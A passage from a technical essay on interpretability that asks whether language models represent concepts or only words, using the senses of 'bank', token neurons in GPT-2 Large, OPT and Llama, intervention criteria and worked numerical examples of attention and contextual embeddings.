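A critic who thinks models have only words expects the first pattern. A model that stored each word's senses separately, like dictionary entries, would show the second, and a concept neuron would show the third. Elman's theory, in which words have only uses, predicts something like the fourth, along with differences between sentences in the same cell. For example, "The canoe drifted towards the bank" might give a value of 6 and "Reeds grew along the bank" a value of 4. The last two patterns are hard to tell apart with noisy data, and Trott and Bergen's experiments suggest that a system could combine distinct senses with finer differences.

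The test has one serious weakness. A neuron that responds whenever "canoe" or "reeds" occurred earlier in the sentence would produce exactly the same four numbers as a riverside neuron. Two more sentences separate them:

| | Riverside neuron | Neuron for "canoe" and "reeds" |
|---|---|---|
| She left the canoe and took out a loan at the bank | 0 | 6 |
| With the loan in her pocket, she swam to the bank | 6 | 0 |

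A neuron that also responded to "swam" would pass the test on the second sentence, so the test needs many sentences in which no single neighbouring word is enough to identify the meaning.

### Changing the activation

A neuron or direction might pass all these tests and still not affect what the model does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that probing is correlational. To show that the model uses the neuron or direction, researchers have to change its activation and observe the output.

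Harding sets two conditions for such an intervention. First, it must reduce the information about the property for every probe that could plausibly resemble how the later layers extract it. For example, a probe's prediction might go from 95 per cent riverside and 5 per cent lender, an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, to 50 per cent each, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Second, it must barely change the predictions of probes for any other property. If the intervention meets both conditions and the model then performs worse, the model was using the information.

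The second condition guards against interventions that simply damage the model. Harding gives the example of BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ... at us", where it should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular and BERT no longer prefers "waves". BERT might have been using that information, or it might have failed because the intervention also scrambled the information about which words belong together.

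No experimenter can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, which makes representation a matter of degree.

An intervention that changes a model's answers in a predicted way is better evidence that the model represents a meaning than one that only worsens its performance. After "The canoe drifted towards the bank", one could shift the activation from the riverside sense of "bank" to the lender sense and ask the model whether this bank is a place or a company. The answer should change to "company", but the model should still give the same answer when asked whether "bank" is singular or plural. An equally large shift in a random direction should change neither answer. Holding the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum showed that the feature can affect the output, but ordinary text never produces such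 values, so a shift within the normal range would reveal more about what the model usually does.

Even a successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found the model's own units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. On a test of editing specific facts in a model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The restricted versions were not entirely random, because their other weights still learned from the model's activations, but the score did not distinguish learned directions from largely arbitrary ones.

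*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines a common argument about attention heads. Researchers often assign a role to a component if removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can find the relevant information in its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. As the title indicates, a component can meet all three conditions and still fail a test of transfer. For "bank", researchers could derive a shift from one set of sentences and test it in sentences with different words and grammar. If the shift represents a change of meaning, it should work in those sentences too.

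### Misreading a sentence

The model interprets most sentences correctly, so it is hard to tell whether an activation corresponds to the model's interpretation or to the correct one. The two differ when the model misinterprets a sentence.

Harding's example is "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose that BERT wrongly classifies this sentence as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

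The same method would work for "The angler walked along the river to the bank and asked for a loan". If a model answers that the angler went to the riverside, the activation should indicate a riverside, and changing it to indicate a lender should correct the answer. Researchers would have to examine the activation at a position after "loan", because a riverside is still a reasonable guess at the word "bank".

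A poor probe might indicate a riverside even when the model represents the correct meaning. The probe's output should therefore predict the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones over many sentences. The correction might also make the word "company" more likely without changing which meaning of "bank" the model represents. Asking the model several questions with different correct answers, such as whether the angler's feet got muddy, would reveal this.

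Researchers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation do not explain a system's behaviour on their own. It also argues that Harding's explanations are less general because she ties representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use for beliefs, and considers a misrepresentation criterion redundant. Beckmann and Queloz defend the idea that internal states can be wrong, citing an argument that training selects states for their effects and so gives them functions they can fail to perform. Errors are useful evidence whichever definition is right, because they separate the model's reading of a sentence from the facts about it.

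### What would count against representation

Failing to find a concept neuron is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that many units can represent a concept together back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. The four-cell test shows how such a concept could escape a search of single neurons. Suppose that two neurons had these values:

| | Bank (river) | Bank (money) | Shore | Lender | Word effect | Meaning effect |
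|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Neuron 1 responds to the word regardless of its meaning, and neuron 2 mixes the two. Their difference depends only on the meaning.

Searches for directions can also miss features. Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost all common ones, so the method could easily miss a feature for something as specific as a riverside. Results also vary with the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data, according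 to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A failed search in one layer is therefore weak evidence about other layers.

If a model reliably gives different answers about the two kinds of bank, its activations must differ between the two cases, because the answers are calculated from them. A probe that finds no difference has therefore missed it. But the difference could still be specific to the word "bank", with no connection to "shore" or "lender".

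Failures of transfer would be good evidence against a shared concept. A probe trained to distinguish the two meanings of "bank" would do no better than chance at distinguishing "shore" from "lender". Shifting an activation would change the model's answers for one word but not for a word with a similar meaning. Fine-tuning the model on a new fact about shores would leave its answers about river banks unchanged. These failures would have to occur across layers and positions, and the same methods would have to succeed with a property that the model is known to represent. Otherwise the failures might be due to the methods.

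The four readings of the critics' claim would each require different evidence to refute:

| Reading | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Architectural: the design assigns no part of the model to concepts | A part of the design that developers reserved for concepts before training. Measurements on a trained model cannot refute this reading. |
| Single-neuron: no neuron stands for one concept | A neuron that responds to one meaning across different words and to little else, on texts chosen without regard to its activation, and that changes the output as the meaning predicts |
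| Distributed: the model represents no concept anywhere | A direction or larger pattern that passes the same tests on new words and sentences, and does clearly better than random labels, random directions and untrained networks |
| Referential: nothing inside the model is about the world | A convincing account of what reference requires, with evidence that the model meets those requirements. Measurements of activations alone cannot refute this reading. |

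## Neurons that correspond to a single token

Researchers have found many neurons in language models that correspond to a single token. Some detect a token, becoming active when it occurs in the text. Others promote a token, making it more probable as the next one. Such neurons seem to support the critics, since they relate to words rather than concepts. The clearest case is a neuron that promotes the word "an" in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers.

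### How GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an"

English speakers say "an apple" but "a lemon", so the right article depends on the next word. A language model has to produce the article before that word. In 2023, two researchers at a hackathon studied how GPT-2 does this.

They first needed a text after which the model would predict " an". (GPT-2's vocabulary usually includes the space before a word, so " an" and "an" are different tokens.) This was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2. With GPT-2 Large they settled on "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent. Without the sentence about the pear, it ranked continuations such as "up" higher.

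The researchers then replaced the apple tree with a lemon tree, which made the model predict " a". To find the parts responsible, they patched activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one block at a time. If D is the score of " an" minus the score of " a", the effect of each patch is

recovery = (D after patching − D in the lemon run) / (D in the apple run − D in the lemon run)

For example, if D were −2 in the lemon run and 2 in the apple run, a patch that brought D to 0 would have a recovery of 50 per cent.

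The feed-forward blocks in layers 0 and 31 stood out (the numbering starts at 0). The block in layer 0 matters for almost any text, so the researchers concentrated on layer 31. Copying the whole block's output recovered 49 per cent of the difference. Neurons in the same block don't affect one another, so the researchers could also patch them one by one. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent. In this text, the block's thousands of other neurons contributed nothing to the choice on balance.

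The researchers ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model to check whether neuron 892 played the same role outside one sentence about fruit. The more active the neuron was, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. However, the model predicted " an" too rarely. The token occurred about 12,000 times in these texts but was the top prediction only about 1,500 times.

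The researchers suspected that neuron 892 at least partly amplifies a prediction that earlier layers have begun to form, and it is probably not where the model determines which article to use. Patching the attention blocks suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" around layer 26. The neuron's input weights also resemble the embedding of " an", and the vector in the residual stream starts to match those weights at about layer 16.

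### Congruence

The researchers called the inner product of a neuron's output weights with a token's embedding the congruence of the neuron with that token:

congruence of neuron i with token w = outᵢ · u(w)

GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so congruence is the neuron's direct contribution to a token's score for each unit of activation. Suppose that the stream has only two numbers and a neuron's output weights are (3, 1). With these invented embeddings, its congruences would be:

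| Token | Embedding | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| " an" | (2, 0) | 3 · 2 + 1 · 0 = 6 |
| " a" | (−1, 1) | 3 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −2 |
| " the" | (0, 1) | 3 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1 |

At an activation of 0.5, the neuron raises the score of " an" by 3 and lowers the score of " a" by 1. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the softmax function turns an addition to a score into a multiplication, so the ratio of the probability of " an" to that of " a" grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If " a" was nine times as probable as " an" before, " an" is now about six times as probable as " a". The 2022 paper had already used the same inner product under the name "static score".

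Neuron 892's congruence with " an" is far higher than its congruence with unrelated tokens such as " had", and higher than that of any other neuron in the model with " an". But high congruence doesn't guarantee a large effect. A neuron with small output weights can contribute more than one with large weights if it is much more active, and later layers can cancel either neuron's output.

### The neuron for "though" and "however"

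The researchers next searched for similar neurons by finding tokens whose most congruent neuron was far more congruent than the second. One was neuron 1921 in layer 28, which matched " though". But on the large set of texts, its activation was a poor indicator of whether the model would predict " though", because the neuron also promotes " however".

They then narrowed the search to pairs in which the neuron was more congruent with the token than any other neuron was, and more congruent with that token than with any other. They ranked these pairs by the product of the two margins. The top pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i". In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation was closely related to how often the model predicted the token.

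The " an" neuron also has a high congruence with " An", "An" and " Ancients", which share letters with " an" but little else. The " though" neuron groups "though" with "however", which is spelled differently but also introduces a contrast. Because it groups tokens by meaning rather than form, the " though" neuron is the better candidate for a concept neuron, although it matches a single token less well.

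This is partly because the search only accepts neurons that favour one token above all others. It therefore excludes the neurons that would interest someone looking for concepts, such as one that promoted "though", "however" and "nevertheless" equally. "An" does well in the search because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, as in "an hour" but "a house", and "an umbrella" but "a university". The cleanly matched "an" neuron that this research began with therefore has almost no conceptual content.

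A list of promoted tokens can also make a neuron look more semantic than it is, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. If the embedding of " though" were (1, 0) and that of " however" were (0.8, 0.6), a neuron with output weights (1, 0) would match " though" exactly and still have a congruence of 0.8 with " however". The similarity in meaning between the promoted tokens would then come from the embeddings.

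Geva and colleagues tested whether the tokens that a neuron promotes most are more closely related than chance would predict. They took ten random neurons from each layer of two models, listed the 30 tokens each neuron promoted most, and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least four of the tokens. In a 12-layer GPT-2, 37 per cent of the tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 16 per cent in lists from random vectors. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 per cent. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but also "burgers" and "sushi". Many neurons therefore promote related words, although most of the tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the true share is higher, because patterns are hard to spot in a list of words and word pieces without context.

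### Neurons that detect a token

The " an" neuron is active just before "an" appears. A neuron that detects "an" would be active at the word itself. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such detectors in OPT, a family of models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it passed these tests:

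- One to five tokens are enough to account for at least 95 per cent of the neuron's activations.
- The neuron is active at least 95 per cent of the time when one of its tokens occurs. Tokens that fail this test don't count as detected.
- The tokens that remain still account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 per cent of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools", regardless of the preceding text. A detector for "bank" would therefore respond equally whether the word meant a riverside or a lender.

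More than 80 per cent of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. The "weather" neuron, for instance, lowers the score of "weather" and raises those of "patterns" and "conditions". This makes sense because the vector at each position starts as a representation of the current token and has to become a prediction of the next one. In the early layers, a neuron rarely promotes the same token it detects.

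Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in later layers that do something more complicated. One in layer 29 of OLMo-7B promotes "these" when the residual stream contains predictions such as "today" or "nowadays", which probably helps the model produce "these days". The neuron's output corresponds to a single word, but it responds to different words that share a meaning, the present time.

| Neuron | When it is active | Tokens it promotes |
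|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, layer 31 | Before "an" | " an", " An", "An" |
| GPT-2 Large, layer 28 | Before "though" or "however" | " though", " however" |
| OPT-66B, layer 5 | At "weather" | "patterns", "conditions" |
| OLMo-7B, layer 29 | Where "today" or "nowadays" would fit | "these" |

Gerstner and Schütze chose their example neurons because they expected them to be easy to interpret, and all are from the last few layers. They warn that other neurons may be less clear.

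### How common token neurons are

Some token neurons appear every time developers train a model of the same design. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activation correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer, and called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) were universal, compared with 4.16 per cent in the small one.

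The most common type of universal neuron (one that the five models share) detects a single word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type are in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to topics. One is active in medical texts, and others respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the neurons largely with automated tests, which work better for words than for topics, so they probably missed many topic neurons.

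The 2025 follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, reports that universal neurons emerge early in training and that, in the deeper layers, more than 90 per cent of them remain universal as training continues. Setting the universal neurons in the first layer to zero damaged the model's predictions far more than zeroing those in deeper layers. If the first-layer neurons are largely word detectors, as Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest, later layers depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons extend the static embeddings, for example by distinguishing "on" as a whole word from "on" inside a longer one.

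Neurons that promote groups of tokens become common in the second half of the network. One of them promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. In the last layers, Gurnee and colleagues found a sudden shift towards neurons that suppress groups of tokens. Oddly, a neuron that suppresses years is more active when the next token is a year. The researchers suggest that several promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than one neuron could.

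There is no comparable count of clean matches for a recent large model, partly because a match is a matter of degree. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measure it with kurtosis. For a neuron whose congruences with all the tokens have the mean μ and the standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = the average of ((congruence − μ) / σ)⁴ over all tokens

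The fourth power gives great weight to outliers. If a neuron had a congruence of 10 with one token in 100 and 0 with the rest, its kurtosis would be about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve. In two models with 7 billion parameters, Avrahamy and colleagues examined neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept. Their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90 per cent of randomly chosen neurons in one model and 95 per cent in the other. Most neurons have lower kurtosis, and Avrahamy and colleagues treat them as mixtures of several concepts.

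However, high kurtosis cannot show whether a neuron corresponds to a concept or a word form. A neuron that promotes only " an" and its variants would have very high kurtosis, and so would one that promotes only words for dogs.

### A "dog" neuron in Llama

*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) used the output layer to search all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The method compares each neuron's input weights with the unembedding table, so it indicates what the neuron might detect. One neuron in layer 26 matched "dog" closely, and also matched "puppy" and words for dogs in other languages. A neuron in the last layer matched "California", along with "Sacramento" and "LA".

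Davies tested the effect of these neurons by holding each one at a range of fixed values. For the "dog" neuron, the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" went from zero at strongly negative values to over 0.9 at strongly positive ones. When asked about its favourite animal, the chat version of the model normally named elephants, cats or sloths as well as dogs. With the "dog" neuron held at 145, it always talked about dogs.

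For the California neuron, by contrast, a strongly negative value made "California" almost certain after "I live in". Davies doesn't explain this, but the neuron's output weights may oppose its input weights, which Gerstner and Schütze found to be common in late layers. If so, the input weights would have been misleading about the neuron's effect.

Most of the matches survived further training. In 75.4 per cent of all neurons, the best-matching token was the same in the chat version as in the original model. But many things have no neuron of their own. Sherlock Holmes has one, but a search for Dumbledore, the headmaster in the *Harry Potter* novels, led to a neuron for "wizard". When that neuron was held at a high value, the model talked about wizards but not about Dumbledore.

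The "dog" neuron looks more like a concept neuron than anything in GPT-2 Large, because its list of related words includes "puppy" and words in other languages, which are linked to "dog" by meaning and often share no spelling with it. The intervention also changed whole answers about pets, not just the word "dog". However, Davies inferred what the neuron detects from its weights and didn't report which texts activate it, so it might respond to "hot dog" and fail to respond to a description of an animal that barks and fetches sticks. The related words might also be in the list only because their unembedding vectors are close to that of "dog".

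### Decoding neurons in the middle layers

All these lists of tokens rely on a table that the model itself applies only after the last layer. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, the results approximate what the final layer can decode linearly. A neuron in a middle layer may produce output that other neurons use but that the table cannot translate.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how serious this problem is in small 12-layer models. Oskin translated the output of each feed-forward block into token scores and compared these with the model's final scores. The angle between the two was about 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. An angle of 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated. A middle-layer neuron could therefore have a coherent list of tokens, as Geva and colleagues found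 in every layer, but contribute little directly to the prediction.

Searching through the output table works best in the layers where one would expect neurons to be about words. It is likely to miss any concept neurons in the middle layers.

### What a match with a token proves

There is good evidence that neuron 892 influences the choice of a word form. It has the right output weights, patching it changes the prediction, and its activation is closely related to predictions of " an" in millions of tokens of other text. None of this is evidence that the neuron represents a concept, because the researchers did not test whether it keeps the same role when the words change but the meaning doesn't.

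The match also doesn't show that the model lacks concepts. To predict "an", a model needs some information about the word that will follow it. In the apple-tree text, it could get this from the word "apple" a few tokens earlier. But in "A person who studies the stars is called", the next words should be "an astronomer", and neither has appeared yet. If neuron 892 is active there, something earlier in the network has used the description to find a word that fits it. The neuron would still simply promote " an", and whatever represents astronomers would be elsewhere.

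Some late neurons are hard to describe in terms of words alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one that is active before forms of the verb "be" in any language. Another neuron in the same analysis depends heavily on the language and is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both are near the end of the network, so a neuron's closeness to the output doesn't determine whether it corresponds to one language's words or to something that several languages share.

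Any system that produces language needs parts that select word forms, whether or not it has concepts, so finding neurons that correspond to single tokens does not show that a language model lacks concepts. Levelt's theory of human speech includes both concepts and parts that select word forms. Gurnee and colleagues compare neurons that promote or suppress tokens to motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract. Human speakers have concepts as well as motor neurons that control the tongue.

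## How a transformer gives one word different vectors in different contexts

A model starts with a static embedding for "bank", which is the same in every context. To distinguish a riverside from a lender, it has to change that vector according to the surrounding text.

### What the static embedding contains

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested whether static embeddings are just placeholders to which the layers later add all the meaning. They studied RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. They grouped its static embeddings using k-means, a standard method that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest centre. They set the number of clusters to 200 and read through them all.

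They set aside 74 clusters that held mostly word pieces or only a few tokens. Some of the others grouped words by form, such as words ending in "-ing". But in 67 clusters the words had clearly related meanings. One contained "legs", "knee" and "neck", and another "split", "divided" and "separated".

People can find a theme in almost any list of words, so Grindrod and Grindrod added a test that didn't depend on their own reading. They used psychologists' published ratings of thousands of words for properties such as pleasantness and concreteness, and compared each cluster with 100,000 random sets of the same size. Sixty clusters had an unusual distribution of ratings for concreteness, 36 for the age at which people learn the words, and 27 for pleasantness. In the cluster around "horrible" and "disgusting", 79 per cent of the 340 rated words had pleasantness ratings below 4, compared with 18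 per cent of all rated words. Grindrod and Grindrod point out that a cluster may reflect something that only correlates with a rating. Still, spelling and grammar alone would hardly sort words by pleasantness.

Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, cites Wen-Yi and Mimno, who found that in the static embeddings of Google's multilingual mT5 models, a word's nearest neighbours were often its translations. In those models, words that share a meaning can be close together before any layer has processed them.

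However, a static embedding has to represent all of a word's meanings at once. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "rock" include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff" as well as "pop" and "punk". Many words also have no static embedding of their own. As *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) notes, Llama 3.1 splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew". The embedding for "crew" contains nothing about opening bottles, so the layers have to build the meaning of "corkscrew" from its pieces.

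### One attention step with numbers

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, the first for water and the second for money, and that the static embeddings are:

- river: (3, 0)
- savings: (0, 3)
- bank: (1, 1)

Suppose also that an attention head uses these vectors unchanged, both to calculate scores and to form its weighted sum. In "river bank", the score of "bank" with "river" is 1 · 3 + 1 · 0 = 3, and its score with itself is 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2. Softmax turns these scores into weights:

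weight of "river" = e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73

weight of "bank" = e² / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.27

The head therefore adds 0.73 · (3, 0) + 0.27 · (1, 1) ≈ (2.46, 0.27) to the vector at "bank". In "savings bank", the same calculation gives the two numbers in the opposite order:

| Text | Static embedding of "bank" | Added by the head | New vector at "bank" | Water minus money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | (1, 1) | (2.46, 0.27) | (3.46, 1.27) | 2.19 |
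| savings bank | (1, 1) | (0.27, 2.46) | (1.27, 3.46) | −2.19 |

A real head first multiplies the vectors by learned weights, and a real model has many heads in many layers, but the principle is the same. The feed-forward block receives the new vector, so a ReLU neuron in that block with input weights (1, −1) would have an activation of 2.19 at "bank" in the first text and 0 in the second.

That neuron responds to water in the preceding text, whatever the current word is, so it doesn't stand for riversides, even though it appears to. If "the" has the static embedding (0, 0) and comes after "river", both of its scores are 0, so both weights are ½, and the head adds (1.5, 0). The neuron then has an activation of 1.5 at "the". The vector at "the" has also changed, although the word's meaning is the same as always.

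### How much a word's vectors vary

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured such changes in ELMo, BERT and a 12-layer GPT-2. For each word in a large set of sentences, Ethayarajh calculated the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different contexts, which is 1 if they all point the same way. The raw values are misleading because the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, even two random words have a similarity of almost 1, so he subtracted the average similarity between random words. The corrected similarity fell towards the upper layers in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer the vectors for two uses of the same word were hardly more alike than those for two random words.

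Ethayarajh's best-known result is that a single static vector could explain, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. This figure probably understates how well one vector could do. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. If their vectors are about equally long, one direction must account for at least 60 per cent of their combined squared length. Yet before the correction for random words, his figure for GPT-2 was only about 30 per cent. That would make sense if the calculation first subtracted each word's average vector, as the standard version of his method does. It would then measure whether the differences between a word's occurrences lie along one line, not whether one vector could replace them all.

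Ethayarajh's other main finding, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most variable vectors, although they have few senses. He infers that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation, and that the models don't simply assign each word one of a few sense vectors. The models could still have a direction that depends only on a word's sense.

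### Separating senses in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, found a direction of roughly this kind in BERT. They used a forerunner of the sparse autoencoder and called the directions it learned transformer factors. One factor responded to the word "left". At the input, the examples with the highest values for this factor included "left his family", "left wing" and "left hand". By layer 2, most of the highest-scoring examples used the word in the sense of leaving, and by layer 4 all of them did.

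Yun and colleagues then tested the factor on a collection of texts in which linguists had marked every word's part of speech. A simple classifier using only the factor's value in layer 4 distinguished the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed verbs and false alarms, of 96.5 per cent. BERT fine-tuned to identify parts of speech scored 96.3 per cent. But this tests grammar more than meaning, since "left" is a verb in "Nothing was left" even though nobody is leaving. A factor for the concept of leaving should also respond to "departed", but all the top examples contained the word "left" itself, so the factor may stand for one sense of one word.

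How early BERT separates senses depends on the sentences. Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, trained linear probes on the outputs of different parts of each BERT layer. With short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", the probes identified senses best in the middle and upper layers. With longer sentences from news and Wikipedia articles, accuracy was about the same in every layer. In a smaller set with one sentence per sense, the probes did very poorly, but this is weak evidence about BERT because a probe trained on the only example of a sense has no other example to be tested on. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that results from short sentences don't generalize to other word positions and longer contexts.

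### When the deciding word comes later

BERT can use the context on both sides of a word, unlike the left-to-right models that almost all current assistants run on. In "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", all the words that identify the sense of "newspaper" come after it.

The same problem arises with "The bank of the river was muddy" and "The Bank of England raised interest rates" if we ignore the capital letter. Both sentences begin with "the bank", so a left-to-right model of any size produces identical vectors at "bank" in every layer, and no probe could tell them apart. The model also has to predict the next word at this point, and since the sentence could continue with either sense, it predicts best by allowing for both.

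A riverside neuron could therefore respond differently to the two sentences only at "river" or later. A search for concept neurons would miss the neuron if it recorded activations only at the ambiguous word.

Researchers can allow for this in several ways:

- They can choose sentences in which the deciding word comes first, such as "The canoe drifted towards the bank".
- They can examine a later position, where the vector also contains information about other words.
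- They can feed the model the text twice, as Springer and colleagues did.
- They can let each position draw on later ones. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) probes word vectors in language models changed in this way. The results then describe the changed model and may not hold for the original.

### Results from larger left-to-right models

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared three left-to-right models on between 156 and 167 pairs of sentences per model. Each pair used a homonym in two meanings, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors at the ambiguous word:

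| Model | Number of layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

(The values for GPT-2 are means and the others are medians.) The distance was greatest in the middle layers and then fell. But the predictions that Scott and colleagues read from each layer kept moving apart and differed most in the last layer. Words with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, showed the same pattern. A small cosine distance in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the distinction.

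It is less clear that these distances reflect word senses. In some examples, such as "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank" and so cannot have affected its vector. As a control, Scott and colleagues used reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the vectors for the same word in these sentences differed much less, with a median distance of 0.22 in the middle layers. This rules out word order as the main cause of the larger distances between homonyms. It does not rule out the surrounding words, because the reordered sentences contain the same words and the homonym sentences mostly do not. A better control would be two sentences that both use "bank" to mean a riverbank but share few other words.

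Scott and colleagues also copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. When they did this in late layers, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next words matched those of the source sentence. This was almost inevitable if they read the prediction at the same position, because after the last layer the prediction depends only on that vector. The overlap of 66 to 79 per cent for homonyms in the middle layers is more informative, since many layers still follow. It shows that the vector contains information about the preceding text that affects the output, though this information may include much besides the word's sense.

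Probes give a different result. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of Google's Gemma-12B to identify the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor, a collection of texts with labelled word senses. Performance fell in the middle layers and partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. Their explanation is that vectors in higher layers increasingly represent the whole text rather than the single word. The probe may also have memorised each word's most common sense.

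The Word-in-Context task avoids part of this problem. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the word itself gives no clue to the answer. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), a 2024 study by Liu and others (a different group from the one behind *Concept Component Analysis*) used this task on Llama-2 and found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In models like BERT, later layers are usually more informative. An early peak makes sense in a model that has to turn each vector into a prediction of the next word, but the studies disagree too much to identify one depth at which left-to-right models determine a word's sense. They used different models and tasks, and the distance between two vectors is a different measure from the accuracy of a probe.

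### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Real models contain neurons like the invented one that responded to water at both "bank" and "the". In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. One responds to astronomy, another to religious texts and another to computer code. Gibson found them mainly by analysing the model's weights.

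The method relies on six first-layer heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of text. Softmax divides every weight by a sum over all positions, so the weight of one token normally depends on all the others. For these six heads, however, the sum changes little from text to text. Gibson took its value from a single sample text and treated it as a constant. Each earlier token then makes a fixed contribution to a neuron's input:

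input from the context to neuron j ≈ Σ p(i) · cⱼ(xᵢ), summed over all positions i up to the current one

Here p(i) is a weight that depends mainly on how far back the position is, and cⱼ(xᵢ) is the contribution of the token there. Gibson describes neuron 704 as a neuron for Commonwealth as opposed to American English. The tokens with the most positive contributions to it include "favour", "centre", "London" and "NHS", and those with the most negative ones include "color", "Texas" and "gotten". Suppose "colour" contributes 4, "London" 2 and "program" −4, and two earlier tokens have a weight of ½ each. If those tokens are "colour" and "London", they add 3 to the neuron's input. If they are "London" and "program", they subtract 1.

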